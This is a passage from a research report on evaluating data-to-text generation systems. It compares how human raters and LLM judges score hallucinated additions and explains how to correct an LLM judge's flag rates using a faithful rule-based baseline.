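| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned language model | 5.31 | 6.74 | 5.43 | 5.75 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.24 | 6.73 | 5.57 | 4.60 |
| OSU-CompLing | Fine-tuned language model | 4.56 | 6.60 | 4.73 | 5.23 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a neural paraphraser | 4.31 | 5.92 | 4.47 | 5.07 |

Human raters scored RDFpyrealb significantly lower for absence of additions than the two best systems, both of which use a language model. Its score did not differ significantly from DCU-NLG-PBN's. It came last for fluency by a wide margin.

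We cannot convert 5.24 into a percentage of outputs with additions, because a few serious additions could produce the same average as many slight doubts. Even human-written texts scored only 5.05 on the one dataset that included them, the DBpedia data with true names, compared with 5.41 for RDFpyrealb and 5.82 for the best system.

Some of the human-written texts may really contain additions, since the LLM judges also scored them below RDFpyrealb (6.67 against 6.86). But human-written texts came first, or occasionally second, in earlier WebNLG competitions. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that raters may judge a text relative to the best current systems. Huidrom and colleagues think the rating guidelines may reward faithfulness and conciseness in ways that do not match how people naturally write.

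### Unfamiliar names and unfamiliar relations

RDFpyrealb was the only system whose scores hardly changed when the names in the data were changed. The table shows how each change in the data affected the scores people gave for absence of additions.

| Change in the data | RDFpyrealb | The five other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names instead of true ones | −0.08 | −0.28 to −0.57 |
| Invented names instead of true ones | −0.02 | −0.12 to −0.63 |
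| Wikidata relations instead of DBpedia ones | −0.47 | −0.38 to +0.31 |

RDFpyrealb's rules treat "Chopin was born in Japan" the same way as "Chopin was born in Poland". The system can therefore serve as a control for whether raters marked down the other systems' texts about swapped names merely because the statements were strange. If raters had marked down strange content in general, RDFpyrealb's scores should have fallen too, but they fell by only 0.08 points for additions and rose slightly for grammar. Most of the decline in the other systems' scores is therefore probably due to the texts themselves.

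The control is imperfect because RDFpyrealb's scores declined slightly on Wikidata relations, from 5.14 with true names to 4.96 with swapped names and 4.90 with invented ones, which is not visible in the averages. On DBpedia relations, it scored 5.41, 5.41 and 5.60, respectively.

Unfamiliar relations were a much bigger problem for RDFpyrealb. Mille, Sabry and Belz (2024), in *DCU-NLG-Small at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, counted 74 relations in the Wikidata sets, of which only 17 had a direct equivalent in DBpedia. Rules written for DBpedia relations would not cover the other 57. By contrast, SaarLST and DipInfo-UniTo scored higher on Wikidata relations than on DBpedia ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that language models had an advantage because their training data included Wikipedia, which usually contains the facts in these triples.

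The drop of 0.47 points does not necessarily mean that RDFpyrealb added more content. Its grammar score fell by about as much, from 4.69 to 4.18, which we would expect if it used clumsy default wording for unfamiliar relations. Its score from the LLM judges for absence of additions also fell, but only from 6.82 to 6.65. Some of the new or reused rules may have been wrong, but nobody has published a count of the additions in these outputs.

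### Clumsy wording and accuracy ratings

Sedoc and colleagues think that unnatural sentences lead people to give lower scores for accuracy. The raters had the data, so they could in principle check a clumsy sentence as thoroughly as a fluent one, but a rater who cannot easily match "elevation above the sea level is 25.0" to a field may suspect an error.

Differences between the human raters and the LLM judges support this explanation. In people's ratings of additions, RDFpyrealb trailed the best system by 0.42 points, or 31% of the gap between the best and worst systems. In the judges' ratings, it trailed by 0.10 points, or 11% of the corresponding gap. The judges also rated it about as high as SaarLST for absence of omissions, but people rated it clearly lower.

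People's accuracy ratings also correlated with their ratings of grammar and fluency. The correlation was about 0.7 across individual Spanish outputs, although only three systems wrote in Spanish. In English, the correlation was weaker in the LLM judges' ratings than in people's. If it existed only because systems that write badly also make more factual errors, we would expect it to be just as strong in the judges' ratings.

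However, LLM judges are not a reliable measure of accuracy either. They often gave the maximum of 7, which hides differences between systems, and they may share the preferences of the language models they evaluate. The explanation is plausible, but the competition did not test it directly by having people rate the same facts in clumsy and fluent wording.

The translation experiments found a similar bias towards believing fluent text. Fluent wording may therefore hide a language model's additions from raters, while clumsy wording makes faithful rule-based text look inaccurate. Both effects would make rule-based systems look worse in human ratings than they are.

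### Rules followed by a paraphraser

In DCU-NLG-Small, Mille and colleagues tried to fix clumsy text by having a neural model rewrite it. The rule-based generator FORGe wrote a complete draft, and T5-Base, a small language model with about 250 million parameters, then paraphrased it. The researchers expected fewer additions and omissions than from a model that works directly from triples, because the draft already contained all the facts.

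Instead, both people and the LLM judges gave DCU-NLG-Small the lowest scores of the six systems for absence of additions and for absence of omissions. Clumsy wording cannot explain the low scores, because people found its texts more fluent than RDFpyrealb's.

The most likely cause is the paraphraser, T5. It had learned from 13,211 pairs, each combining a FORGe text with human-written descriptions of the same triples. If some of those descriptions contained facts that the triples lacked, T5 would have learned to add facts, for the same reason that models trained on journalists' summaries do. A small model may also lose or change facts because it is not very capable.

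The errors did not show up in the automatic scores. The paraphraser raised the system's BLEU score on the WebNLG test set from 40.6 to 51.4, although T5 had seen a small part of that set in training. Mille and colleagues also submitted FORGe's drafts without paraphrasing, but Sedoc and colleagues report no human ratings for them, so we cannot tell how many of the errors were already in the drafts.

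This is evidence against only one small paraphraser. DipInfo-UniTo, another hybrid of rules and a language model, came second for absence of additions.

### Correcting a judge with a baseline

A rule-based program can show how far to trust a judge, provided that people have checked the program's outputs. Let p be the true share of outputs with additions, s the share of those outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of faithful outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

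observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a program never adds unsupported content, its true rate of additions, p, is zero, and the observed rate equals the false-positive rate, f. Llama 3.3 flagged additions in 2.9% of outputs from Lango and Dušek's program. Experts found no additions in those outputs, so f is about 2.9%.

Experts found major hallucinations in 5% of Llama 3.3's own outputs, and the same judge flagged 4.4% of those outputs. In 1,000 such outputs, we would expect 50 with major hallucinations and 950 without. The judge would wrongly flag about 28 of the 950 (2.9%). Since it would flag 44 in total, only about 16 of its flags would be correct, and it would catch about a third of the 50 outputs with major hallucinations.

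The raw rates therefore understate the difference between the two systems. By the judge's count, Llama adds content only about one and a half times as often as the program.

If we know s and f, we can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate of another system:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

### How uncertain the correction is

The estimate that the judge catches a third of additions depends on only 100 inputs that people checked, and it assumes that the judge raises false alarms equally often for both systems. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions. The range for Llama's true rate is the one compatible with five errors in 100 outputs.

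| Assumption | False-alarm rate | Share of additions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Program 0%, Llama 5% | 2.9% | 33% |
| Program 0%, Llama 1.6% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Program 0%, Llama 11.3% | 2.9% | 16% |
| Program 2%, Llama 5% | 1.9% | 52% |
| Fewer false alarms on Llama's texts | 1.8% | 54% |

The judge could therefore be excellent or nearly useless.

The case in the last row is realistic. On the data with invented names, the judge flagged 1.8% of Llama's outputs, compared with 3.6% of the outputs from the same program. The 1.8% includes any real additions as well as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate on Llama's texts can hardly have been higher than that. Either the program added content there, or the judge raises fewer false alarms on Llama's texts than on the program's.

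The prompt may have contributed to such a difference. It instructs the judge to look for new facts, but also to identify only errors "relating to the fluency of the text", and then to ignore fluency. The instruction to identify only fluency errors looks like a leftover from another prompt. If the judge followed that instruction, it would have flagged clumsy rule-based sentences that added nothing to the input.

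Other features of the study could bias the result in the opposite direction. Llama 3.3 also helped select the programs, so its false-alarm rate on the finished program may be unusually low. When it judges its own output, it may label a detail as supported for the same reason it added it. The experts also counted contradictions as hallucinations, whereas the judge's prompt covered only new facts.

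The results for BART, the third system in the study, show that the same correction does not work for every system. The experts found major hallucinations in 40% of BART's outputs, and the judge flagged 51%. With a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the judge would have to catch 123% of the outputs with major hallucinations to reach that figure, which is impossible. Sampling error could explain some of the discrepancy, and the judge may also have flagged misspelled names, which the experts counted separately. BART's errors may have been easier to spot than Llama's.

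Human raters can also raise false alarms. In the E2E challenge, crowd workers reported more additions for TUDA's hand-written templates than for any other system, so treating TUDA's true rate as zero and subtracting its reported rate would give the neural systems negative rates of addition. A baseline can correct for false alarms only if its texts are about as likely to cause them as the texts of the system under test.

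### Measuring missed additions

A faithful baseline shows how often a judge raises false alarms, but not how many additions it misses. This matters most when the false-alarm rate is high. With swapped names, the judge flagged 20.9% of Llama's outputs and 6.9% of the outputs from GPT-4.1's program. If all the flags on the program's outputs were false alarms and the judge caught every real addition, Llama's true rate would be 15%. If the judge caught only a third of the real additions, Llama's true rate would be about 54%.

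Researchers could use the same rule-based program to measure how often the judge misses unsupported content. The program would describe four triples, and the researchers would remove one triple from the record before showing the record and the text to the judge. The text would then contain exactly one fact that the record does not support, and the share of such texts that the judge flags would estimate s. The unaltered records would also give f, without manual annotation of each text.

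This method would probably overestimate how many natural additions the judge catches. A whole extra fact, such as a birthplace, is easier to notice than a single word such as "prestigious". Researchers could make the test harder by inserting short phrases from additions that people have found in real outputs, and by having a person polish the rule-based sentences so that clumsy wording does not attract attention.
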